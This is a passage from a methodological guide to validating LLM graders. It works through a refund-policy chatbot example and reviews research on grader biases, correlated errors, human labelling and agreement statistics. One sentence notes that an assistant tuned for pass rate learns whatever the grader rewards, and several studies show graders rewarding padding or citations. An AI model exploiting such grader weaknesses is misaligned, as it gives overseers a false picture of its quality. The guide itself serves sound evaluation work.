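| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion in the prompt improved GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with human ratings, but adding a definition raised the correlation by only 0.001. Phi-3 did worse with the definition. Mistral's perplexity matched human ratings more closely than the scores it gave under any prompt. On criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

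Detail mattered more for unusual criteria. On one set of stories, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. The refund criterion is also unusual, because a model can learn from its training data what fluent English looks like but not that this shop's store credit ends on day 60.

If a more detailed definition has little effect, the model may already have understood "fluency" as the raters did, or it may have ignored the definition. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. It also wouldn't show that a grader was too strict, since subtracting a point from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All of these models are also now old.

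Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested two newer graders, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions from Taiwanese national examinations. For twelve questions, Lin removed the marking criteria but kept the official answer. The share of score variation that came from the answers rather than the graders barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin removed the official answer too, that share fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

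The shop's policy text serves much the same purpose as an official answer, so Lin's result is another reason to include it in the prompt. But only the criterion rules out extras such as free postage, so the shop most needs to test clauses like that one. Lin's experiment also had no human raters and mainly measures whether graders agree with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels can increase that agreement without bringing the graders' judgments any closer to people's.

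Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by reversing criteria from HealthBench, the health-advice benchmark. They kept the conversation and answer the same, so each verdict should have changed with its criterion. Their grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In a separate experiment, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict reversed, as it should have, in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

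That grader is small and old. Another small model wrote the reversed material, so some pairs may have been faulty despite a manual check. Some reversals also can't produce the expected change. For example, a reply that never mentions postage fails both "offers free postage" and its reversal, "tells the customer to pay the postage".

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested a milder change on more recent graders. They kept the score descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. Subtracting the new score from 6 converts it back to the old scale. Since a grader can give different scores even when nothing has changed, they ran the original version twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline.

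On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 repeated its own score 86.2% of the time and gave the equivalent score after the reversal 81.9% of the time, a loss of about 4 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97.7% to 80.8%, a loss of 17 points, and GPT-4o-mini lost 25 points. Across seven graders and five test sets, the reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations. The shop avoids this problem by using "pass" and "fail" instead of numbers. If it adds a criterion for tone to the same prompt, though, the two criteria may affect each other's verdicts, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

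### Position, length, leniency and self-preference

Some grading errors follow a pattern unrelated to the criterion. These are worse than random ones, because developers who tune an assistant for a high pass rate will tend to train it to do whatever the grader rewards.

Position bias occurs when a grader compares two answers and favours one because of where it appears. The way to measure it is to run each comparison in both orders. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, did so with 15 graders on sets of 30 answers made from true and false statements. An answer's quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Some answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. The researchers fitted this model to the verdicts:

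log-odds that answer *a*, shown first, beats answer *b* = (θ*a* − θ*b*) + *c*(*xa* − *xb*) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, and *x* is 1 if the answer has the empty clauses and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *c* is the grader's preference for answers with those clauses, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. The table lists six of the graders.

| Grader | Sets of answers | Elaboration (*c*) | First position (κ) |
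|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 |

A κ of +1.36 means that the first of two otherwise equal answers wins about 80% of the time. The stronger recent models show little bias toward empty elaboration but can still have a large position bias, although the Opus figure comes from a single set. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8 all identified the five best answers because each pair was run in both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. The shop's grader reads one reply at a time, so position would matter only if the shop used the grader to compare two versions of the assistant.

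Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Researchers measure it by comparing short and long versions of the same content. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version every time but marked down obvious filler, so it seems to have rewarded apparent substance more than length. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect with citations. The researchers added source labels and evidence blocks to one of two answers with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with these additions 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length alone did not explain the effect.

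Lin reports that graders with a rubric do not reward length. Longer answers to the same question did score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but Lin compares the models that wrote the answers and argues that length did not cause the higher scores.

A grader is lenient if it scores the same outputs higher than people do on average, and strict if it scores them lower. In the AAAI study, every model except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores for logical correctness, even to wrong answers. Some recent graders are strict instead. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven sets of outputs that people had rated on graded scales, and all three scored below the raters on six of them. On essays by language learners, people put 36.3% of ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three models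 put more than 4.2% there. The raters may have followed conventions that the graders' rubric left out. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. The shop's grader passes 8,200 replies when 8,000 are good, so it is lenient by only 2 percentage points, but it gets 1,000 replies wrong.

Self-preference means a grader scores its own model family's outputs higher than they deserve. A high score alone doesn't show this, because the family's outputs may be better. Testing for it requires graders and outputs from at least two families, and preferably human scores. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade their own and each other's answers to 24 questions and found no sign of self-preference. But most of those questions came with an official answer, which leaves little room for favouritism, so the result is weak evidence about graders working without one.

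### Separating the grader from what it grades

An average score depends on both the quality of the outputs and the strictness of the grader. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to separate the two. In one of their examples, a researcher called Florence compares two models, A and B, on 50 questions. She and an automated grader each score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The regression gives each answer a position φ on a continuous scale:

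φ = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*L*

*G* is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for Florence, and *L* is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The regression also estimates nine cutpoints that divide the scale into the ten scores. The difference between the two graders is 2β₁, and between the two models it is 2β₂. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each coefficient. In the paper's simulated data, 2β₁ is negative, 2β₂ is positive, and neither range includes zero. The automated grader is therefore stricter than Florence, and A is better than B.

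An example with invented numbers shows why the separation is useful. If β₀ is 0, β₁ is −0.5, β₂ is 0.4 and the cutpoint between scores of 6 and 7 is 0, the chance of a score of 7 or more is 1/(1 + *e*^−φ).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | φ = 0.9, chance 71% | φ = 0.1, chance 52% |
| Automated grader | φ = −0.1, chance 48% | φ = −0.9, chance 29% |

Both graders rank A first. But if Florence had graded only B and the machine only A, her team would have compared 52% with 48% and chosen the worse model.

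Dubois and colleagues look for self-preference by adding a term for each combination of grader and model. Suppose the automated grader belongs to A's family and puts A another 0.6 higher on the scale. The gap between A and B would then be 1.4 for the grader and 0.8 for Florence, and the extra 0.6 would be the possible self-preference. In the paper's own simulated example, the ranges overlap too much for a firm conclusion.

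The regression can also explain low agreement. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, meaning no agreement beyond chance, but it rises substantially once the researchers remove each grader's average strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from some graders being consistently stricter than others, which a team can correct for much more easily than erratic verdicts.

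*LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's short introduction to the framework, explains that the method also works for pass-or-fail verdicts. The shop could fit it to the 200 replies that have both human and machine verdicts and add reply length as a predictor. With only 40 bad replies in the sample, the uncertainty ranges would be wide.

### Whether a second grader helps

A second grader is useful to the extent that it gets right what the first gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with language models, which can reason before giving a verdict. They ran two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and the three language models on 5,003 output-criterion pairs that people had labelled. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.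 Yet when the language models judged one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and the Decider in 5.

The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales and looked at how the three language models had judged the same 84 cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. Using each company's more expensive model made little difference to the result for Jev.

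Some of these errors are debatable. Jev made 72 of them on sets with several raters per output, and the raters had disagreed among themselves in 62 of those cases. The graders may share a defensible interpretation of the rubric that differs from the average rater's. Whether or not that interpretation is defensible, adding a second grader that shares it won't bring the verdict closer to the human label.

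The shop's numbers show what this does to a majority vote. Its grader passes 30% of bad replies, which is 600 a day. Suppose the shop uses three graders with that error rate and takes the majority verdict. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least two of them pass a bad reply would be

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

and 432 bad replies would pass. If all three made the same mistakes, the vote would change nothing and 600 would pass. Now suppose that whenever one grader passes a bad reply, each of the others does so 96% of the time. One simple way to get this rate is to have the three always agree on about 94% of bad replies and err independently on the rest. The majority would then pass 0.94 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.216 of the bad replies, or about 29.5%. Two extra graders would catch roughly 10 of the 600. The 96% comes from confident errors on other tasks, so the shop's own figure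 could be much lower, but it would have to measure it.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that no combined vote of several judges significantly beat the most accurate single judge. They also tried cascades, in which a decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a language model. When the fallback language model came from the cheaper tier, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same data they tested it on. Cascades often cost less than half as much as the best language model.

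The shop can test a second grader on the same labelled sample, where the first grader passed 12 bad replies and failed 8 good ones. The second grader is worth considering if it corrects many of those 20 errors and still judges the other 180 replies correctly. One that repeats 18 of the errors isn't worth considering, even if it comes from another company. Code that works out the remedy from the order record may complement the first grader better than another language model would.

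### When correcting a bias makes grading worse

A team that knows its grader favours long answers can sometimes correct for this by subtracting the effect of length. Xu and colleagues tried this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. In some pairs, the worse answer is deliberately the more attractive one. On one group of these, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while people did so 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted using human verdicts, raised the grader's agreement with people on this group from 58% to 86% but made almost no difference on ordinary pairs.

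Correction is riskier without human verdicts. In a set of news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length meant the method found 43% of the best summaries instead of 52%. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is less persuasive because GPT-4's rankings may favour longer answers.

More comparisons wouldn't have helped, because adding some amount δ to the quality of every elaborated answer in the model above and subtracting δ from *c* leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. A long answer that does well could have a quality of 3 and no help from its length, or a quality of 2 and one point of help. The verdicts fit both accounts equally well, so the software's estimate depends on its built-in assumption that quality and length are unrelated. In the researchers' simulations, the correction went from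 helping to doing harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Such a correlation is likely for the shop, because a reply has to be long enough to name the remedy.

There are two ways to get the missing information. One is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Both have the same quality, so any consistent preference between them, after allowing for position, must come from the wording. The other is to collect some trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With 10 or more trusted verdicts per set, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per budget, though the trials drew on just 60 sets of answers and the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. The rule was also cautious, and with 40 trusted verdicts it applied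 the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was a misleading cue.

Telling the grader to ignore a feature can make it worse at comparing answers. Zhao and colleagues tested increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations on pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. People confirmed that the complete answer was better in 91 of 100 pairs. Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called most of the rest ties. The strictest instruction, which told graders when to declare a tie, removed the bias towards citations but also most of the grader's ability to tell the answers apart, with GPT-5.5 choosing the complete answer only 2% of the time.

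A two-step method avoided most of this loss. The grader first recorded each answer's conclusion and supporting evidence without the citation formatting, then compared the records. With this method, the five graders in the test chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time. The method cost five to six times as much as a single call.

### Checks a team can run

The shop can test its grader by changing one thing at a time and comparing the verdicts before and after. It should first grade the 200 replies twice without changing anything, since some verdicts will differ anyway.

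| Change | What the verdicts should do |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of two replies, if the grader compares pairs | Favour the same reply as before |
| Add a polite sentence that contains no information | Stay the same |
| Delete the rule against promises the policy doesn't offer | Change from fail to pass for a reply that gives the right remedy but also promises free postage |
| Extend the full-refund period from 30 to 45 days in both the policy and the rubric | Change from fail to pass for the reply that promised the headphones customer a full refund on day 40 |
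| Exchange the words "pass" and "fail" throughout the rubric | Reverse for every reply |

Suppose 4 of the 200 verdicts change when the grader runs again with nothing altered, and 14 change after staff add the polite sentence. The extra 10 are probably due to the sentence. If 12 of the 14 go from fail to pass, the grader is rewarding padding. An even split between the two directions would suggest that the added text makes the grader less consistent but not more lenient.

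The last change in the table avoids the difficulty with reversed criteria, because a reply that passes under one version must fail under the other. A random sample may contain only one or two replies that promise free postage, so staff should write about a dozen for the deletion test. At the price RAND paid per essay, grading the 200 replies six times (the original run, the repeat and the four changes that apply to single replies) would cost about $5.

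## Testing the grader against human labels

Changing the rubric or padding a reply shows whether the grader's verdicts change when they should, but not how often they are right. A grader whose verdicts don't change when someone adds a polite sentence may still be wrong about store credit every time. To measure how often the grader is right, the shop in the constructed example needs people to judge a sample of the same replies.

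### Drawing and labelling the sample

The order of the steps matters.

1. Draw replies at random from everything the grader will judge.
2. Have two people label each reply separately, without seeing any machine verdict.
3. Settle the replies on which they disagree, and keep both original labels.
4. Set part of the labelled replies aside before anyone adjusts the grader's prompt.
5. Run the final version of the grader on the replies set aside and compare the verdicts.

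A random draw gives every reply the same chance of selection. The agents' daily corrections can't replace it, because if a test took its bad replies from those the grader had failed, the grader's measured specificity would be 100%. Customer complaints are also a poor source, because the woman with the headphones has no reason to complain about a promised refund until the shop refuses to pay it.

When the two labellers disagree, a third person can consult the policy and decide, still without knowing the grader's verdict. If most of the disagreements concern one kind of reply, the criterion probably has a gap. The manager should then fix the wording and have staff relabel the affected replies, since early and late labels may follow different rules because of criteria drift.

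### Why people label first

People who see a machine's answer before giving their own tend to move towards it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with mock criminal cases. Each of 150 lay people in Spain judged three defendants. Every case came with seven witness statements, all pointing the same way, and participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They believed an AI system was helping them, but the researchers had scripted its assessments to be right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

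One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group judged first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. The table gives the share of each group that reached the verdict the witnesses supported.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the assessment on screen, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
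| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Labellers were correct much less often when they had first seen a wrong machine assessment, and more often when they had first seen a right one. In both cases their labels moved towards the machine's verdict. Showing labellers the verdict first therefore undermines a test of the machine, because it raises agreement whether or not the machine is right.

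In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. Where the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the assessment first. Where the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71 respectively. The wrong assessment therefore moved the average by about ten points, but not past the midpoint of the scale. The benefit of seeing a correct assessment was no longer statistically significant.

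*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this research as showing that people who see the machine's answer first usually agree with it blindly, but only a minority did so in either experiment. In the first, 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, 58 chose the right verdict, and 67 settled on "medium". In the second, between a fifth and a quarter of each group accepted at least one of the three wrong assessments. Most people noticed an error, but many only partly corrected it.

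The size of the effect on the shop's staff is hard to estimate. They know the refund policy better than lay people know criminal evidence, but they can't choose "medium", and they have 200 replies to get through. People may also defer more at work than in an experiment. Agudo and colleagues cite figures on RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials depart from its rating 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend.

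The people who judged first were right 66.2% of the time on their own, but only 43.2% of the time after seeing the wrong assessment (the middle row of the table). The second figure was no longer significantly better than the other group's. Labelling first therefore helps only if the label is final. A team that shows its labellers where they disagree with the grader, and invites them to revise their labels, loses most of what it gained by hiding the grader's verdicts.

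Suppose the shop did this and its staff changed 5 of the 20 disputed labels to match the grader's: 2 of the 8 good replies that it failed and 3 of the 12 bad replies that it passed. Agreement would rise from 90% to 92.5% and specificity from 0.70 to 0.77, even though the grader hadn't changed. If the disputed replies need rechecking, the person who does it should see both verdicts without knowing which came from the grader. The recheck should include some undisputed replies, because people and the grader can both be wrong about a reply in the same way.

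The agents who answer customers always know the grader's verdict, because they see only the replies it failed. Warning them that the grader can be wrong may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports experiments in which warnings reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from AI advice during a simulated medical task. The researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether the AI's errors were false alarms or missed cases.

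### What can go wrong with unaided labels

Hiding the verdicts leaves the labellers without help. When the criterion is complex, the essay on incorporating humans calls this "black-box labeling". Besides the labour involved, it objects that a single number is hard for anyone else to interpret, and that the labellers' errors are partly biases, which more labels won't average out. The essay allows a few exceptions, such as the well-paid assessors that NIST, the American standards institute, hires for its Text REtrieval Conference.

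Its remedy is nugget-based grading, in which experts list the required facts. The essay's author is also working on software that matches facts people have already identified to the responses. This would make labelling less tedious, because people wouldn't have to read similar passages repeatedly, but labellers would again see a machine's suggestions. If the software overlooks a sentence that promises free postage, a labeller who relies on its matches may overlook it too. People should probably search the responses themselves when their labels will be used to test a grader.

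The shop can still borrow the idea of small factual questions. On the labelling form, labellers could first record which remedy the policy gives for the order, which remedy the reply states, and whether the reply promises anything else. These answers determine the verdict. When two labellers disagree, their answers also show whether one of them miscounted the days or they read the reply differently.

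Even a few labelling errors can distort the result. Suppose staff wrongly marked three good replies as bad, and the grader passed all three. The sample would appear to contain 43 bad replies, of which the grader failed 28, so its specificity would appear to be 0.65 instead of 0.70. Only three of the 200 labels would be wrong, but when most replies are good, mislabelled good replies make up a noticeable share of those labelled bad. This is the main reason to pay for two labellers.

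### Keeping some labels away from the prompt

Someone tuning the grader's prompt reads the grader's errors, rewrites the instructions and tries again. After enough rounds, the prompt fits the labelled replies, including quirks particular to them. The grader's score on those replies then overstates how well it will do on new ones.

When a team tries several grader prompts and reports the best one's score, chance alone can inflate that score. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with people on exactly 90% of replies in the long run. On a sample of 200 replies, each prompt's score would typically land about two points above or below 90%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score around 93% on average, about three points too high. Real prompts for the same model make many of the same errors, so the gap would usually be smaller.

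The remedy is to tune on one set of labelled replies and report results from another. Any worked examples in the prompt must also come from the tuning set. If the shop had only 200 labels and held back half, it would have about 20 bad replies for the test, which is very few. The shop would do better to keep all 200 for the test and label about 100 more for tuning. Once somebody changes the prompt because of a result on the test replies, those replies become part of the tuning set, and the next test needs new ones.

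One run of the test may not be enough. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistently judge models score when they repeat the same task. Running the grader three times on the held-back replies costs little compared with the labels and shows how much of its disagreement with people comes from verdicts that change between runs.

### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

The table gives the day's counts for the shop's grader. The numbers in brackets are the counts to expect if the grader still passed 82% of replies but picked them at random.

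| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 7,600 (6,560) | 400 (1,440) | 8,000 |
| Bad replies | 600 (1,640) | 1,400 (360) | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the grader and the labels match:

(7,600 + 1,400) / 10,000 = 90%

A random grader with the same pass rate would match the labels on 6,560 + 360 replies, or 69.2%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between that chance level and perfect agreement the grader covers:

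κ = (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.68

Youden's J leaves the mix of good and bad replies out of the calculation and uses only the grader's success rate on each:

*J* = 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65

A useless grader can have high raw agreement with the human labels. A grader that passes every reply agrees with them 80% of the time, because 80% of the replies are labeled good, but its kappa and J are both 0. The table compares it with the shop's grader and a hypothetical stricter one.

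| | Shop's grader | Passes everything | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Good replies failed per day | 400 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Bad replies passed per day | 600 | 2,000 | 200 |

The shop's grader scores higher than the stricter one on agreement and kappa, but lower on J. The stricter grader makes more errors in total, 1,400 against 1,000, but most are false alarms, which take an agent some time to read. It lets through a third as many wrong promises. J gives the error rate on bad replies the same weight as the error rate on good ones, even though good replies are four times as common. None of the three measures accounts for how serious an error is, so a team that reports only one of them has partly decided which errors matter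 without discussing it. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this.

Kappa also depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose the shop improves its assistant until 95% of replies are good, and the grader keeps its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70. Its kappa would fall from 0.68 to 0.50, while J would stay at 0.65. Raw agreement would rise to almost 94%, but a grader that passed every reply would reach 95% and appear better. Kappa on one dataset is thus a poor predictor of a grader's quality on another, and a drop in kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the grader has got worse.

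J also has a weakness, because it stays the same only if the two rates do. As an assistant improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes, and the remaining bad replies may be the hardest for the grader to detect. Specificity would then fall, which is one reason to repeat the test.

### How much 200 labels can tell

The sample of 200 contains only 40 bad replies, and the estimate of specificity rests on those 40. An approximate 95% margin of error is

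1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40) ≈ 0.14

The specificity is therefore 0.70, give or take 0.14. The grader passes about 320 bad replies a day if the true value is 0.84, and about 880 if it is 0.56. Sensitivity, estimated from 160 good replies, has a margin of only 0.03. J is 0.65, give or take about 0.15, with most of that uncertainty coming from specificity, so the sample might not be enough to tell the shop's grader from the stricter one.

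The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of bad replies, so halving it takes four times as many bad replies, or about 800 labels in all. A margin of 5 points would need roughly 1,600 labels. If two people each spent a minute on every reply, their combined time would be 53 hours. More labels are needed as the assistant improves, because bad replies become rarer. If 95% of replies were good, a sample of 200 would contain about ten bad ones, and the margin on a specificity of 0.70 would be 28 points.

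Rare failures are harder still to measure. Even if none of the 200 replies asks a customer to email her card number, the assistant may sometimes do so. If it did so in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing no case in 200 would be (1 − *p*)^200, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. The clean sample is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 such replies a day. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or ten replies a day, people would have to read about 3,000 replies without finding a case. Because this failure is easy to recognise, it makes more sense to search all 10,000 replies with code.

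Many teams in specialist fields can't afford more labels. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each. They note that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of a grader's reliability, but that the estimate can be too noisy to use when there are few labels. Their method tries to pick a more typical sample. Several other language models score every output, and software measures how closely the grader agrees with them on the full set. The software then draws 20 random samples, and people label only the one where that agreement is closest to its value on the full set.

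Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement or correlation, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and teams would need 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The researchers estimated that this would save $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. The advantage was smaller when deciding whether a grader clears a set threshold, which is the decision many teams face. The method beat random selection in 65% of comparisons on that decision, compared with 84% when estimating the agreement or correlation itself.

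The method assumes that if the grader's agreement with other models is typical on a sample, its agreement with people is typical there too. This assumption is least safe where language models make the same mistakes, as they did on most of the confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined. The grader's agreement with the other models can be typical on a sample that contains unusually few of the errors they all share. The simple margins of error above also don't apply to a selected sample, because they depend on a random draw. For the shop, where each label takes a minute of staff time, drawing more replies at random is the better way to reduce the noise. The case for choosing the sample is much stronger when oncologists do the labeling.

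### When more than one verdict is defensible

Everything so far assumes that each reply has one right label. This is nearly true for a refund deadline, though careful people might disagree about a reply that gives the customer "about two months" to claim store credit. It often isn't true for tone. A single reader may think that "No refund after 30 days. Store credit only." could reasonably pass or fail, depending on what "suitable" means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Labelling forms usually hide it by making people choose one answer.

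An invented case shows how that choice can lead the shop to pick the wrong grader. The shop labels 100 replies for tone. Sixty are clearly polite, 20 are clearly rude, and 20 are so curt that either verdict would be reasonable. Forced to choose, the staff pass the curt ones. Grader A also passes them but misjudges 10 of the 80 clear replies. Grader B judges all 80 clear replies correctly but fails the curt ones.

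| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when people must choose one verdict | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement when either verdict counts for curt replies | 90% | 100% |

With forced choices, grader A looks better than grader B, even though B made no identifiable mistake. Their ranking reverses because B and the human labelers decided the ambiguous cases in opposite ways.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much forcing raters to pick a single verdict affects which grader gets selected, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models as graders. In their alternative, raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Graders selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with these fuller labels. The loss isn't typically that large, but a team can't work out its own loss from forced-choice labels alone, because they don't show whether a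 rater who chose "pass" was sure or guessing.

A majority vote among labellers doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the doubt to a single label. The shop could add an "either" box to its labelling form for tone. If staff tick it often, the manager needs to decide whether curt replies should pass. If she wants them to, she can write that into the criterion, and B would then be clearly wrong on 20 replies. If she doesn't mind either way, she should leave those replies out when she compares graders, and remember that A would give a noticeably higher pass rate than B for the same assistant.

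### Agreement with experts

Few people can label reliably in specialist fields, so a comparison often rests on one expert. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) built a grader to decide whether language models could answer students' questions about their Python exercises. The grader compares each answer with an expert's answer and scores it from 0 to 5 for covering the same teaching points. To check the grader, the researchers had a subject expert score 100 model-written answers on the same scale.

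Averaged over three runs, the grader matched the expert's score exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in almost 92%. The linearly weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to their size, was 0.655. This means the average gap between the grader's and the expert's scores was about a third of what chance would produce.

That may be good enough for ranking models over many questions. But a grader that misses the expert's score 45% of the time is a weak basis for deciding whether one student receives one answer, depending on where the pass mark lies. The figures are also probably optimistic, because the researchers refined the grader's prompt on the same 100 answers. Those answers were not a random sample, since half were long-winded and half were short and incomplete. That mix is sensible for exposing a grader's weaknesses, but it doesn't predict accuracy on ordinary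 answers. All 100 came from language models, yet the researchers also used the grader on teachers' answers to compare the models with human performance. The test therefore doesn't show whether the grader treats a teacher's hurried two-line hint as the expert would.

A comparison that uses one expert score per answer doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree, which matters for interpreting any agreement figure. Suppose two experts each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 95% of the time, and all errors are independent. The experts would agree with each other on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of answers. A perfect grader would agree with either expert only 95% of the time, and a grader that is right 90% of the time would reach 86%. That 86% is only 4.5 points below what a second expert would achieve, although it looks mediocre against 100%.

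Teams should compare the grader's agreement with each expert's original labels to the experts' agreement with each other, which is why the labelling procedure keeps the originals. Using the labels settled by discussion instead would make the comparison unfair, usually in the grader's favour, because discussion has removed some of the experts' mistakes. If having two experts label every answer costs too much, the second can label a random part of the sample.

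A grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be a worse judge. The experts may differ on scattered borderline answers, while the grader gets a whole category wrong, such as every order between day 31 and day 60. Agreement rates may not show this difference, so someone has to read the disputed answers. If the experts also disagree with each other, the problem is more likely in the criterion; otherwise it is probably in the grader's prompt, the information it receives, or the model itself.

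## Estimating the true pass rate from machine verdicts

The shop's grader passed 82% of the day's replies, above the 80% minimum for keeping the assistant in service. But the grader fails some good replies and passes many bad ones, so 82% isn't the share of replies that are good. The shop can estimate that share using the sensitivity and specificity it measured on its 200 labelled replies. The estimate's margin of error is much wider than you might expect with 10,000 verdicts.

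### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A pass can come from a good reply that the grader judged correctly or from a bad one that it got wrong. Call the true share of good replies θ, the sensitivity *q*₁ and the specificity *q*₀. Correct passes make up θ*q*₁ of all replies, and mistaken passes make up (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀). The expected raw pass rate is their sum:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

For the shop, that is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. Collecting the terms in θ gives

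*p* = (1 − *q*₀) + *J*θ = 0.30 + 0.65θ

where *J* is Youden's J.

| Replies that are good | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 95% | 91.8% |
| 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 0% | 30% |

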